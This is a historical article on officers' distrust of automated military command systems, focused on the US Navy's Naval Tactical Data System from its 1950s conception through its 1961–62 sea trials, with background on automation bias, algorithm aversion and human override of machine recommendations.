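# Military officers' distrust of automated command systems, from the Naval Tactical Data System to AI decision support

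## What it means for an officer to distrust a machine

Armed forces began using computers in command in the mid-twentieth century. Early ones gathered radar reports and drew them on a screen. Later ones recommended which aircraft to shoot at, and some could launch the missile. Officers have doubted these machines all along, from the captains who received the Naval Tactical Data System, a network of shipboard computers that the US Navy took to sea in the early 1960s, to the commanders who work with artificial intelligence in 2026. Their doubts affected what forces bought, how crews used it and the rules on firing. Crews sometimes disbelieved a machine that was right and sometimes believed one that was wrong.

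Command and control is the military term for the arrangements by which a commander learns what is happening, decides what to do, and has orders carried out. A computer can be used at any of these steps.

### What a commander answers for

An officer who follows or ignores a computer's advice answers for the result, while most people who do so risk little. The Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commanding Officer* describes a US Navy captain's responsibility for the ship as "absolute" in both its 2002 and 2013 editions, unless a competent authority relieves the captain of it. Captains may have subordinates carry out the details, but they stay responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command. The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025) lists authority and responsibility as the key elements of command, and by its definition a commander is a commissioned or warrant officer.

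The Navy's regulations on pilots, the local experts who guide ships through difficult water, offer a close parallel, though they do not deal with computers. A pilot is "merely an adviser to the commanding officer", so a captain who follows a pilot's bad advice onto a sandbank still answers for the grounding. An exception is the Panama Canal, where the assigned pilot controls the ship's movement. A navy can therefore give control to someone other than the captain, but here that required an explicit rule for one known stretch of water.

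Officers have a reason to be cautious however accurate a machine is, because the captain, unlike the computer, can face a court-martial.

### Showing, recommending, acting

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who studied how people work with machines, divided the tasks a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. For a commander, the first two are effectively one job, since both end in a picture on a screen. A machine can therefore show the situation, recommend an action, or act.

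An automated command system can show, recommend or act. It shows the situation when it plots a radar track, the running record of one object's position, course and speed, in a warship's combat information center, the compartment where the crew collects and plots such reports. It recommends when it labels the track hostile and puts it at the top of a list of targets. It acts when it launches a missile at the object. A decision-support system shows or recommends, and a person may accept or reject what it produces.

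A command system's recommendations depend on its tactical picture, so an officer who makes every decision to fire may still rely on the system to identify a track as hostile.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defense missile system, with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard one. Both can be set either to recommend targets or to fire on their own. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot identifies and ranks threatening tracks but fires only if a person authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. Aegis crews get the same two behaviors by switching on different preset firing rules.

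A Patriot crew can automate identification separately from firing, letting the machine label a target friend or foe while the crew still fires by hand. "A human authorized it" can therefore mean either that an officer weighed the evidence or that an officer accepted the machine's label and pressed a button.

### Too much reliance and too little

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

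Distrust, in the broad sense that fits officers' conduct, is unwillingness to rely on a machine's output, shown in what officers say, how they use the machine, or rules that limit its use. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, for trust that falls short of what the machine can do, so calling an officer distrustful in their sense implies that the officer misjudged the machine. The broad sense leaves open whether the officer was right, which is usually the interesting question.

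Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See refine this idea with specificity, which is whether a person's trust attaches to particular functions of the machine or to the whole of it. This distinction matters for weapons because an officer might rightly trust a system's reading of an aircraft's height but doubt its identification of whose aircraft it is.

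The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined misuse of automation as overreliance on it and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the Army Research Laboratory, used both terms.

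Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and operators can have good reason to stop responding to an alarm that seems accurate on paper. Suppose an alarm detects every hostile aircraft and wrongly goes off for only 1 percent of harmless ones. A designer could truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. But if one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, the alarm will sound about eleven times per thousand aircraft, and ten of those alarms will be false. A crew that keeps running to its stations for false alarms will stop responding. Parasuraman and Riley blamed the design of such systems, which often balances false alarms against misses without accounting for how rare the real event is. They used the term "abuse" for designers and managers installing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they held that abuse can cause both misuse and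 disuse.

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Reliable machines make the problem worse because their operators are less alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

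### The experiment behind "algorithm aversion"

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the opposite tendency, which is to reject a machine's advice in favor of human judgment even when the advice is right or the machine is known to be better. They wanted to explain why people kept choosing human experts even though statistical formulas usually forecast better (by 10 percent on average in a pooled analysis of 136 studies).

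In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. They read the files of real past applicants and forecast how each had ranked among classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model built from the same data made its own forecasts. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

- one made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each was;
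- one watched the model's 15 forecasts and saw how far off those were;
- one saw both;
- one skipped the practice.

All participants could then earn a dollar for each of ten more forecasts that fell within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened in every study that varied what participants had seen, although the model was better in all of them. On the business-school task the humans' forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's. On a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, the humans had 90 to 97 percent more. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83 percent saw the model win, and even these winners' witnesses chose it less often than people who had never seen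 it work. (That last gap was statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test it.)

Dietvorst and colleagues favor the explanation that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing the same mistake. In their first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without seeing them and 2.47 after seeing their own errors, a difference small enough to be chance. Expectations of the model were also too high. In one study, people with no experience of it guessed that it would predict the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it did so for only 6.

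Wounded pride may explain part of the effect, since participants seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though that comparison is between two separate studies. It does not explain all of it, because the effect persisted when participants chose between the model and a stranger.

These results may not fully carry over to a warship. The participants were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, and they were accountable to nobody. The larger difference is that they had the same data as the model, so betting on their own judgment was a mistake. An officer may have heard a radio call or read an intelligence report that never entered the computer.

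Aversion to algorithms is not universal. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, people trusted friends over software for recommending books and jokes, but sometimes trusted the machine more on logic problems. Dietvorst's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* showed that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. An override switch may therefore let operators correct some of a machine's errors and also make them willing to use it at all.

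### When an override pays

The value of an override depends on which cases the officer picks. Suppose 100 tracks, each either friendly or hostile. The machine labels 90 correctly. The officer, judging alone, gets 80. These invented figures do not yet settle the matter, because it also matters how the errors overlap. Let them overlap like this:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
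| Machine right | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Machine wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

An officer who always overrides the machine, using their own judgment on every track, gets 80 right, while an officer who never overrides gets 90. Always overriding corrects the 6 tracks that only the officer had right but introduces errors on the 16 that only the machine had right.

Now suppose that on 5 of those 6 tracks the officer has information that the machine lacks. Perhaps a pilot has reported a broken transponder (the device that answers a radar's request for identification), or a tower has phoned to say a delayed airliner has just taken off. An officer who overrides the machine on those 5 tracks and accepts its label on the other 95 gets 95 right, more than either could alone.

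The final score is 90, plus the overrides that fix an error, minus the overrides that create one, so overriding raises the score only if more than half of the overrides are right. This officer and the machine disagree on 22 tracks, and the officer is right on 6 of them, or 27 percent. Feeling that the machine is wrong is therefore a bad reason to overrule it, but knowing a fact missing from its data is a good reason.

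In the table, it counts as algorithm aversion when an officer rejects a label that the machine got right, and as automation bias when an officer accepts a wrong label against their own first judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin scored an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in this way. The scoring suits a long series of trials better than a single engagement (firing on a target and the steps that lead to it), because one wrong override does not prove that an officer was averse to machines.

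An overall accuracy figure counts shooting down an airliner and letting an attacker through as one error each, although their consequences differ. It can also make a useless machine look good. If 95 of every 100 aircraft are friendly and the rest are hostile, a computer that labeled every aircraft friendly would be 95 percent accurate and miss every attack. An officer therefore learns more by asking which tracks the machine gets wrong, and whether they include attackers, than by asking how accurate it is.

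### Where distrust shows

Officers' distrust can show in what they say, whether they use the system, the rules they write and what their service buys, and these signs often conflict.

Even in the laboratory, participants who had watched the model rated their confidence in it about as high as their confidence in the human forecaster, yet most of them still bet on the human. A survey of officers' opinions is therefore weak evidence of what they will do at a console. The West Point study benefits from measuring cadets' opinions of AI separately from their response to its advice.

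In 1962, captains refused to use the Naval Tactical Data System even though the Navy had already committed to it. Institutions decide what to buy, and the people who sign the contracts seldom use the equipment on watch.

Rules are the hardest evidence of distrust to interpret. Doctrine, a force's official guidance on how to fight, may require a person to approve every shot, which looks like distrust of the machine, but a crew that approves whatever appears on the screen isn't acting on any distrust. A crew that doubts its system may also have orders to run it in automatic mode. The service that gave the order may not trust the machine much either. Missiles can arrive faster than people can decide, so a service may accept a machine's errors because the alternative is no defense.

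## The Naval Tactical Data System and the captains who refused it

In 1962 some officers about to command the US Navy's new guided-missile frigates learned that their ships would carry the Naval Tactical Data System. Several went to the project's office to object. Boslaugh, in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, remembers them insisting that "no damned computer was going to tell them what to do" and saying they would take their ships to sea but would not turn the system on.

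David Boslaugh, the main witness to these events, disagreed with the captains who refused the system. He worked on the project as a Navy engineer and wrote its history after retiring as a captain. He describes the visits without giving names or numbers.

Two documents from the period provide a partial check on Boslaugh's account. Graf's *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System* (1964) described the project for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Graf worked for an outside research firm but relied on interviews with the project's own staff, laboratory and contractors, so the study is only partly independent. Its chart of project officers lists Boslaugh as a lieutenant who finished graduate school in 1962. He may well have met the captains himself, but his account of the 1950s comes from other people, mainly through interviews and letters that he cites.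 The other document, *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961), is a student thesis from the Naval War College. Its writer admitted to having no technical qualifications and wanted to explain shipboard computers to line officers, the kind who command ships.

### Plotting aircraft by hand

Before the computers, the crew in a combat information center built its picture of the sky by hand, much as crews had in the Second World War. From Boslaugh's description, the work went roughly like this:

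1. A sailor at a radar screen picked out the blip of an aircraft and called its bearing and range.
2. A plotter marked the point on a table or board.
3. When the radar showed the aircraft again, the plotter added a second mark. The line between the marks gave the course, and its length divided by the time between them gave the speed. The ship was moving too, so somebody had to allow for that, often on a maneuvering board, a sheet of paper printed with a compass rose and range rings.
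4. The plotter wrote the course, the speed and a track number beside the line, with the height if anyone had measured it, and noted whether the aircraft was friendly, hostile or unknown.
5. Another sailor read the track out over the radio to the other ships.

No ship could plot a large air attack alone, so the ships of a task force divided the sky into wedges. Each ship plotted the aircraft in its own wedge and directed the fighters and guns there. Every ship also kept a summary of all the wedges in grease pencil on a large sheet of transparent plastic, lit from the edges so the marks glowed in the dark compartment. The plotters stood behind the sheet and wrote backwards so that the officers in front could read it. From this summary, an officer had to decide which attacker was most dangerous, check that nobody else was already shooting at it, and choose a gun, missile or fighter to use against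 it.

The method mostly worked during the war, though sometimes only barely. John Connally, who later became Secretary of the Navy, was directing a task force's fighters when a mass attack by Japanese suicide aircraft nearly overwhelmed the plotters. He had to stop directing the whole group and guide a single pair of fighters himself. In October 1945 Admiral Ernest King, then Chief of Naval Operations, complained to the Navy's technical bureaus that the display of radar information was "slow, complicated and incomplete" and that crews could not handle more than a few raids at once.

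### Why it would fail against jets

Jets flew almost twice as fast as Second World War aircraft. At 600 knots an aircraft covers 10 nautical miles a minute, so its position on the plot is soon out of date, and the error grows until the plotter updates it.

According to a history of the Royal Australian Navy's combat computers that Boslaugh quotes, experienced sailors could call out and plot twelve contacts a minute. If one team works through *n* tracks in turn at that rate, it returns to each one every *n*/12 minutes. In that time, an aircraft flying ten nautical miles a minute covers 10*n*/12 nautical miles.

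| Tracks on the plot | Time between marks on one track | Distance flown at 600 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 seconds | 5 nautical miles |
| 12 | 1 minute | 10 nautical miles |
| 20 | 1 minute 40 seconds | about 17 nautical miles |
| 60 | 5 minutes | 50 nautical miles |

Terrier, the anti-aircraft missile on the new frigates, had a range of about 20 miles. With 20 tracks on the plot, an attacker could fly 17 miles between marks. The team needed two marks to work out course and speed, so a newly detected aircraft could cover that distance before they knew where it was going. A ship's search radar had a range of about 100 miles, which a jet could cross in ten minutes. In that time, a team with 60 tracks would mark each attacker three times, the last as it arrived.

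A real task force had many teams, so it could handle more than one team could. But the twelve-a-minute rate leaves out the time needed to work out courses, read tracks over the radio and decide what to shoot at.

In a 1948 exercise, the Royal Navy sent jets at its own task forces from several directions and heights. The crews could plot and engage about 12 raids at a time, each raid being a single aircraft or a formation flying together. Above 20 raids the organization broke down, and neither experience nor extra people helped. In a similar US Navy exercise in 1950, ships failed to record a quarter of the attackers, and officers assigned guns or fighters to only about three-quarters of the rest. At those rates, about 44 of every 100 attackers would have got through even if every assigned weapon had hit. Boslaugh takes both sets of figures from Dennis Bailey's 1991 book on the Aegis cruisers.

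The War College thesis, written before anyone had tried the new system at sea, broadly supports him. According to *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea*, grease pencils and voice radio had been adequate in the war, but commanders now got information that was often too old to use or garbled by the people who relayed it. Graf also describes hand plotting as easily overloaded.

### What the new system did, and what it left to people

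Several attempts to automate the job had already failed. Boslaugh describes electromechanical machines with too many moving parts to be reliable, and then electronic ones with too many vacuum tubes. The Canadian navy came closest with a digital system it tried on two minesweepers in 1953. The equipment nearly filled the after half of each ship and kept overheating, and the government stopped paying for it after 1956. Officers who had followed these efforts had some reason to expect another failure.

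The American system grew out of Project Lamplight, a study of North American air defense that began in 1954. Part of the study considered how to extend SAGE, the Air Force's computer network for air defense, to ships. SAGE's computers filled buildings. An earlier proposal for the fleet put all the computing on one "master ship", but Commander Irvin McNally, a radar specialist, thought the enemy would attack that ship first and that losing it would blind the whole task force. He wanted every major warship to have its own computers, built with transistors so that they would fit. Boslaugh, in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, writes that Jerrold Zacharias of MIT, who knew the SAGE machines well, read McNally's paper and told him that one of the two men was wrong, but endorsed the paper anyway.

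McNally and Commander Edward Svendsen, who had built codebreaking computers for the Navy, then turned the idea into a specification for a system with four functions.

The Naval Tactical Data System was designed to track aircraft. An operator still found and marked each blip on a radar screen, but the computer worked out the aircraft's course and speed and displayed a symbol showing whether it was friendly, hostile or unidentified. McNally first asked for 1,000 tracks at once, but the number later came down to 250.

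It would share tracks between ships. A radio link would join the computers, so that every equipped ship saw the same picture without anyone reading positions aloud. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* puts the interval between exchanges at under ten seconds, in which a 600-knot aircraft flies less than 1.7 nautical miles. (The tracks themselves were only as fresh as the operators' last marks, so the gain in practice would be smaller than this.)

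The Naval Tactical Data System would assess how dangerous each hostile or unknown aircraft was and rank them. Graf notes that the computer could do this only to the extent that people had given it strict rules beforehand.

The system would also recommend a weapon, either a gun or missile on a particular ship, or a particular fighter. If it recommended a fighter, it would also calculate the course to steer. Lines on the screens would connect each target to its assigned weapon, so that two ships did not waste missiles on the same aircraft.

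Operators still detected and identified aircraft, officers accepted or rejected the system's recommendations, and a person pulled the firing key. The system displayed information and recommended actions, but it did not carry them out. McNally and Svendsen meant it to take over repetitive work and aid officers' judgment, according to Boslaugh, who interviewed them both.

The Navy approved the specification for the Naval Tactical Data System in April 1956. New systems then took an average of 13 years to get from approval to sea trials, but Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, wanted this one to get there in five years.

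### Mountbatten at the printer

Much of the early doubt came from people who knew the technology, such as Lord Louis Mountbatten, the head of the Royal Navy, who had specialized in signals and understood radio engineering. In the spring of 1958 he visited the Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego to see the first live tests of the radio link. Boslaugh recounts the visit in *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System*, based on what the project officers told him in 1995.

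The Americans, British and Canadians wanted their ships to exchange tracks but had not agreed on a format. The American link sent 30 bits (ones and zeros) at once. The British preferred to send 36 bits one after another, which left more room for catching errors and, they thought, would be cheaper.

In the laboratory's test, a computer on shore sent a word to the research ship *Rexburg*. A box on the ship changed every one to a zero and every zero to a one and sent the result back. The computer then added the two words together. If it sent 101100 and got back 010011, the sum was 111111, so a perfect exchange printed only ones and any zero was an error.

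Mountbatten saw far too many zeros on the printout and concluded that the American way of sending data was at fault. Svendsen told him that faulty equipment was probably to blame, but did not convince him. Mountbatten was due to see Burke after the meeting, so Svendsen sent Commander Stan Foote of Burke's staff to Washington on a night flight. Foote caught Burke as he was leaving for Connecticut, got on the plane with him and asked him not to give way to Mountbatten.

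Meanwhile Svendsen and two colleagues went through the printouts at a house in San Diego. Random errors should have been scattered evenly over the 30 positions. After a couple of hours they saw that two positions had many more errors than the others, which pointed to two badly tuned circuits in *Rexburg's* equipment. Apart from those two positions, the link was working very well. They stayed up all night writing a paper defending the American format.

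Mountbatten's doubt was reasonable, since the errors were real and he was qualified to judge them. His mistake was to look at how many errors there were and not at where they occurred. A bad method would have caused errors in every position, whereas a bad part would cause them in the position it handled. He may also have been quicker to suspect the method because his own navy had a rival one. Svendsen was hardly neutral either, and he sent Foote to reassure Burke before he had found the fault, though his guess turned out to be right.

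The two bad circuits explain the errors, but they don't show that the project was right to judge the American format better than the British one. Both the British and the Canadians eventually adopted the American format, which became NATO's Link 11.

### How *Oriskany* became a test ship

The project easily got two new frigates, *King* and *Mahan*, for its trials. Its officers also wanted an attack carrier, because only a carrier would allow a proper test of the system's control of fighters. They had *Oriskany* in mind, the only carrier in the Pacific Fleet with a large enough modular combat information center.

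Burke would not order the trial, which would take one of the Navy's 13 attack carriers away for most of a year to test a system that most senior officers did not want. Even someone who liked computers could have objected on those grounds.

According to Boslaugh, the Pacific Fleet came to offer *Oriskany* through a chance meeting. In the fall of 1959 its commander, Vice Admiral H. G. Hopwood, was at a wedding in Washington, and his ride back to the hotel did not turn up. Lieutenant Erick Swenson, one of Svendsen's assistants, was at the chapel, offered him a lift and talked about the project all the way. Hopwood invited him in, and Swenson went on for another two hours. Back in Hawaii, Hopwood asked his four senior staff officers to vote with him on whether to offer the ship. They all voted no. Hopwood voted yes, told them they had been outvoted, and had them write the offer.

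Boslaugh got this from a 1993 interview with Annette Swenson, so it is a family story and may have been embellished. The vote still fits everything else known about opinion in the fleet. *Oriskany* entered the San Francisco Naval Shipyard on March 30, 1961, and had the system on board by September.

*Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*, a later chapter of Boslaugh's history on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, describes a briefing that Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh of the project gave the Pacific Fleet staff in May 1961. The staff had heard rumors that the equipment would fail, that ships fitted with it would be unable to work with others, and that the yards would have to tear it out. Stoutenburgh told them that a normal repair took about 15 minutes. If every computer failed, the consoles would still work as ordinary radar screens, and the ships were keeping their voice radios and plotting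 boards.

### A computer would give captains orders

The frigate captains' first complaint, that a computer would tell them what to do, was also the most widespread. Graf reports that an informal survey early in the project found line officers 20 to 1 against the system, but doesn't say who ran it or how many people answered, so the ratio is best read as "nearly everyone". Graf adds that many people in the fleet understood little of the technology and saw it as a threat to the "divine right of command". Boslaugh similarly writes that in 1955 hardly anybody knew what a digital computer was, and that officers imagined taking orders from a robot.

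Ignorance was a convenient explanation for the people building the system, and it probably accounted for much of the captains' resistance, but not all of it. The War College thesis of March 1961 devotes its second half to whether computers could make military decisions. It calls the question controversial and concludes that there were sound reasons to automate some of them. Captains who feared that the machine would one day do more than advise were worrying about something an officer's thesis had proposed the year before.

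Officers also quarreled over rank. The radio link needed one ship to act as "net control" and assign the other ships their addresses on the network. McNally and Svendsen insisted that any equipped ship, however small, should be able to do this. Some senior officers were angry because it sounded to them like letting a frigate captain run the task force, but the requirement stayed. Boslaugh says these officers confused a radio chore with command, and his description of the job supports that.

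The project officers told the captains that the system was an aid to their judgment. This was true of the 1962 design, which ranked threats and recommended responses that no captain had to follow. But a computer now also produced the tactical picture behind the recommendations.

Even before the Naval Tactical Data System, captains had never seen the whole sky for themselves. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* describes a commander as "utterly dependent" on data that had passed through radio operators, talkers, plotters and evaluators, any of whom could get it wrong. With the new system, captains mainly lost the ability to turn round and question the sailor who had plotted an aircraft's track.

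### A computer would fire nuclear missiles

The captains insisted above all that no computer was going to fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. The project officers replied that it would never fire a weapon on its own, and the specification did leave the firing key to a person. The tactical computers sent the missile and gun systems only target coordinates and signals indicating which target had been assigned to which system. The weapons' own computers reported back when they had locked on.

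A captain had no easy way to check this from a desk in Washington, and the objection had some merit. McNally and Svendsen had chosen computers whose programs the Navy could change without rebuilding the machine, because they expected the system to grow. The assurance was therefore good for the equipment going into the frigates, but it could not bind whoever designed the next version.

### Sailors could not maintain it

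Throughout the project, people complained that digital equipment was too exotic for ordinary sailors, and Graf lists the question of who would run and repair it among the major arguments against adoption. Svendsen had seen sailors master the Navy's codebreaking computers and even suggest improvements to the circuits. This was a good answer to the complaints, but he could not give it because those machines were secret.

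He could, however, train people. At his suggestion the Navy created a new enlisted specialty, the data system technician, and picked the first ones from experienced volunteers. About 75 enlisted sailors and a similar number of officers went to San Diego. They started in 1958 on wooden mock-ups because the real consoles had not arrived. Later the engineers tested the system by day and the sailors practiced on it at night. The system's future users therefore had some say in its design. Commander Billy Brown's team of naval operators, for example, helped write the specification for the shipboard version.

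Problems at the test site also gave the doubters some evidence for their fears. By the middle of 1959 the first model of the computer was hard to maintain, barely fast enough and not very reliable. Boslaugh recalls many crashes during the tests. Sometimes the system instead ran out of control, as if the program had taken over from the operators. Pressing two particular buttons at once could stop it, and the sailors called these "coffee break combinations" because they could go for coffee while the programmers looked for the cause.

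The project replaced the computer with an entirely new design, which Univac, the contractor, promised to have ready in nine and a half months. The specification also called for at least two computers in every ship, so that if one failed the other could carry on with reduced capacity. Graf records that when the sea trials began, Navy crews ran and repaired the equipment on all three ships without help from the contractors. This objection got the clearest answer of any, after three years of training. But the technicians were hand-picked, so it remained unclear how a less carefully chosen crew would manage.

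### What the doubters were not told

Navy officers were not hostile to new machines in general. Boslaugh describes how, a week after Pearl Harbor, the captain of the carrier *Lexington* kept a radar expert on board solely to maintain the radar. He argues that officers accepted radar quickly because they could immediately see its value.

The captains could not see what the new system was worth because the Navy had hidden the evidence. The reason for the five-year deadline was Top Secret. Senior officials did not want the Soviet Union to learn that the American surface fleet could not stop a mass jet attack, so they also kept the exercise results from many of their own officers. The classification marks in the thesis are a small confirmation of this. Most of its pages, including those explaining how computers work, are marked "unclassified", but the page on how badly hand plotting coped with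 modern weapons is stamped "secret".

Codebreaking made things worse. Outside experts thought that transistors and digital computers were too immature for use at sea, as Boslaugh, in *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, relates. Alfred Bettis, who was in charge of developing the computer, knew that the features that alarmed them were already running in the codebreaking machines. All he could tell them was not to worry, it would work. When another officer, Edmund Mahinske, wrote a magazine article on what digital computers could do for the Navy, including directing combat, Svendsen had it classified in case readers guessed about the codebreaking. (He then hired Mahinske.)

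In 1962 the Navy was asking captains to accept an unfamiliar machine in a hurry, and nobody would tell them why. Anyone who had stood a watch in a combat information center knew the general problem, and King's complaint about radar displays had appeared in a Navy magazine in 1946. But knowing that plotting was hard work was very different from knowing that about half of the attackers would get through. Some of the captains might have changed their minds if they had seen the figures from 1950. It is hard to be sure, because part of their objection was to the idea of a computer in command at all, and the figures had no bearing on that.

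The project survived because Navy leaders protected it. When officers began to say openly that they would do all they could to stop it, Burke let it be known that he would tolerate no interference. He personally approved the officers assigned to it and kept them there for at least five years, when a normal tour was two or three. In September 1960, a year before the first shipboard trials, he ordered two more sets of equipment, for the nuclear-powered carrier *Enterprise* and the cruiser *Long Beach*. Connally, who became Secretary of the Navy in early 1961, gave the project the same support and asked for regular informal briefings. He did not need persuading, because he had directed fighters from a plotting room himself.

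Burke's term ended in 1961 and Connally resigned that December, though Boslaugh's opening scene makes it sound as if both were still in charge when the captains came to complain. By 1962 the captains were objecting to decisions that the two men had already made. The project officers politely explained the system to them but didn't mention what Boslaugh thought would happen to any captain who actually refused to switch it on. He would probably lose his ship at once and might face a court-martial.

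He cites no captain who carried out the threat. By then *Oriskany*, *King* and *Mahan* had spent the winter testing the system at sea, and Graf found that line officers were still reluctant to accept it during those trials.

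## Sea trials and combat use of the Naval Tactical Data System

The Navy tested the Naval Tactical Data System on shore from April 1959 to November 1961 and at sea from October 1961 to April 1962. Both rounds produced enough failures to encourage its critics. Yet Boslaugh, in *Legacy of NTDS*, counts ten American warships at sea with the system by the end of 1965, and by then their officers wanted it to do more.

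### The tests on shore

At the San Diego laboratory, engineers connected equipment from three contractors for the first time, and much of it did not fit together. For example, Boslaugh writes that the project used "input" for data entering the central computer, but some contractors used it for data entering their own devices. Robert McMannus, a laboratory engineer, kept a list of all the mismatches and had pushed through solutions by April 1959. Boslaugh was glad that this happened in a laboratory, because on a warship it would have badly embarrassed the project.

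Testers then ran one function at a time, such as tracking aircraft or guiding a fighter, and later several at once. The program crashed repeatedly. Each of the sailors' "coffee break combinations" of buttons exposed another fault for the programmers to correct.

These tests showed less about the ships' system than they seemed to, because the project had replaced the computer partway through and Univac had rewritten the ships' program from scratch with a new programming language. After a few months of corrections, the new program ran well at a second site in San Diego, and nobody saw a reason for it to behave differently at sea.

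### Six months at sea

The Operational Test and Evaluation Force tests the Navy's new equipment at sea. It reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations so that the offices that develop a system do not evaluate it themselves. Its independence was limited in this case. Rear Admiral William Irvin, who took over the force in 1960, had just been the project's sponsor on the naval staff, and he chose Lieutenant Commander Chandler Swallow, who had worked in the staff's project office, to run the trial. Boslaugh admits that this looks like a conflict of interest but argues that the Navy's leaders wanted to find the faults and fix them, and Swallow did report many.

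Edward Svendsen, who had led the project, ran the first phase on *Oriskany*, *King* and *Mahan*. Sailors typed in imaginary aircraft, and everything worked while the numbers were low. As the load grew and the crews switched on other equipment, the programs failed repeatedly. Univac's programmers worked through each night on shore, and an aircraft flew the corrected tapes out to *Oriskany* in the morning. Svendsen wanted a few more months, but a delay would have upset the ships' schedules and given critics a reason to cancel the project.

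One fault came from navigation. Before satellites, a ship estimated its position from its course and speed since the last good fix, and the error grew during the day. The ship used this estimate to calculate where each aircraft was, so if the estimate was three miles out, so was the position it reported for every aircraft. An operator on another ship would see a radar blip with no symbol on it, take it for a new aircraft and start another track. The system sometimes held three tracks on one aircraft. Programmers solved this with a routine called "gridlock", in which the ships used radar to measure their positions relative to one master ship.

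The computers also ran out of room for tracks. Supervisors were supposed to delete the tracks of aircraft that had flown away, but they missed some, and these accumulated until the program failed, usually within four hours. A rarely used part of *Oriskany*'s program contained a single wrong instruction. Every few days the program reached it, set the clock in one of the ship's three computers to zero and stopped all three. A few times this happened during a mock mass attack.

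During the trial, which ended on April 1, 1962, the programs failed at least once a day, and sometimes three or four times. The equipment was more reliable. The project had hoped each computer would run for 200 hours between failures, and they averaged 1,500, or 1,500 to 1,700 according to Graf. In eight months only 25 of the 26,670 circuit cards in the seven computers failed. A chief petty officer, suspected of holding back his failure reports, told the officer collecting them, "Hell, it don't hardly ever fail sir." The captains of all three ships said they could manage with fewer technicians.

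Swallow's tests had built up to 20 groups of aircraft attacking at once, about the number at which hand plotting had broken down in the Royal Navy's 1948 exercise. He reported that no attack had overwhelmed the system except when the program failed, and that it was about ten times faster and more accurate than plotting by hand. Boslaugh takes this from Swallow's 1994 letter and gives no supporting measurements, so "ten times" is best read as an enthusiastic impression.

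Rear Admiral Charles Bergen, who had replaced Irvin, wrote that he would have had to reject the system if the equipment had performed as badly as the programs. He was more lenient about the programs because programmers could correct them without great expense, given time. The Navy gave the system provisional approval, and some of the testers and programmers stayed aboard when the ships sailed for the western Pacific in June. They returned in December with much better programs, and the Chief of Naval Operations gave full approval in March 1963.

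The Navy began spending money on production equipment before the trials ended. It authorized the detailed design in December 1961 and began planning to equip 17 more ships in March 1962. The trials showed what needed fixing but had little effect on whether the fleet would get the system.

### An answer that came too fast

Several senior officers visited the ships during the trials and tried the function that ranked threats and recommended weapons. Most were uneasy and told Swallow that using it meant giving up their judgment to a machine. He eventually concluded that the speed bothered them. The recommendation appeared before they had lifted a finger from the button, and he thought they would have been happier if the computer had taken longer. Swallow kept reminding them that these were recommendations, not orders, and that they could always add information and ask again.

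The officers had reason to be wary of an instant answer, because it gave no clue to what the computer had considered or left out. When a staff officer takes ten minutes over a recommendation, the commander can watch the work and ask about it. Slowing the computer down to make it look thoughtful would have made no sense, since the Navy was buying speed. Swallow's offer to add information and try again helped a little, because an officer could see whether a new fact changed the answer.

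### Moving the firing key

In 1960, the Navy approved moving the missile firing key into the Naval Tactical Data System. Captains who objected in 1962 insisted that no computer would fire their nuclear missiles, and the project officers assured them that the system would never fire a weapon on its own.

On the first ships to carry the Naval Tactical Data System, the system only passed targets to separate weapons equipment, which had its own consoles and analog circuits. One operator of this equipment assigned targets to the missile and gun systems. Another, the engagement controller, had missiles loaded onto the launcher and fired them. The designers had kept this equipment so that an unproven computer could not weaken the ship's defenses.

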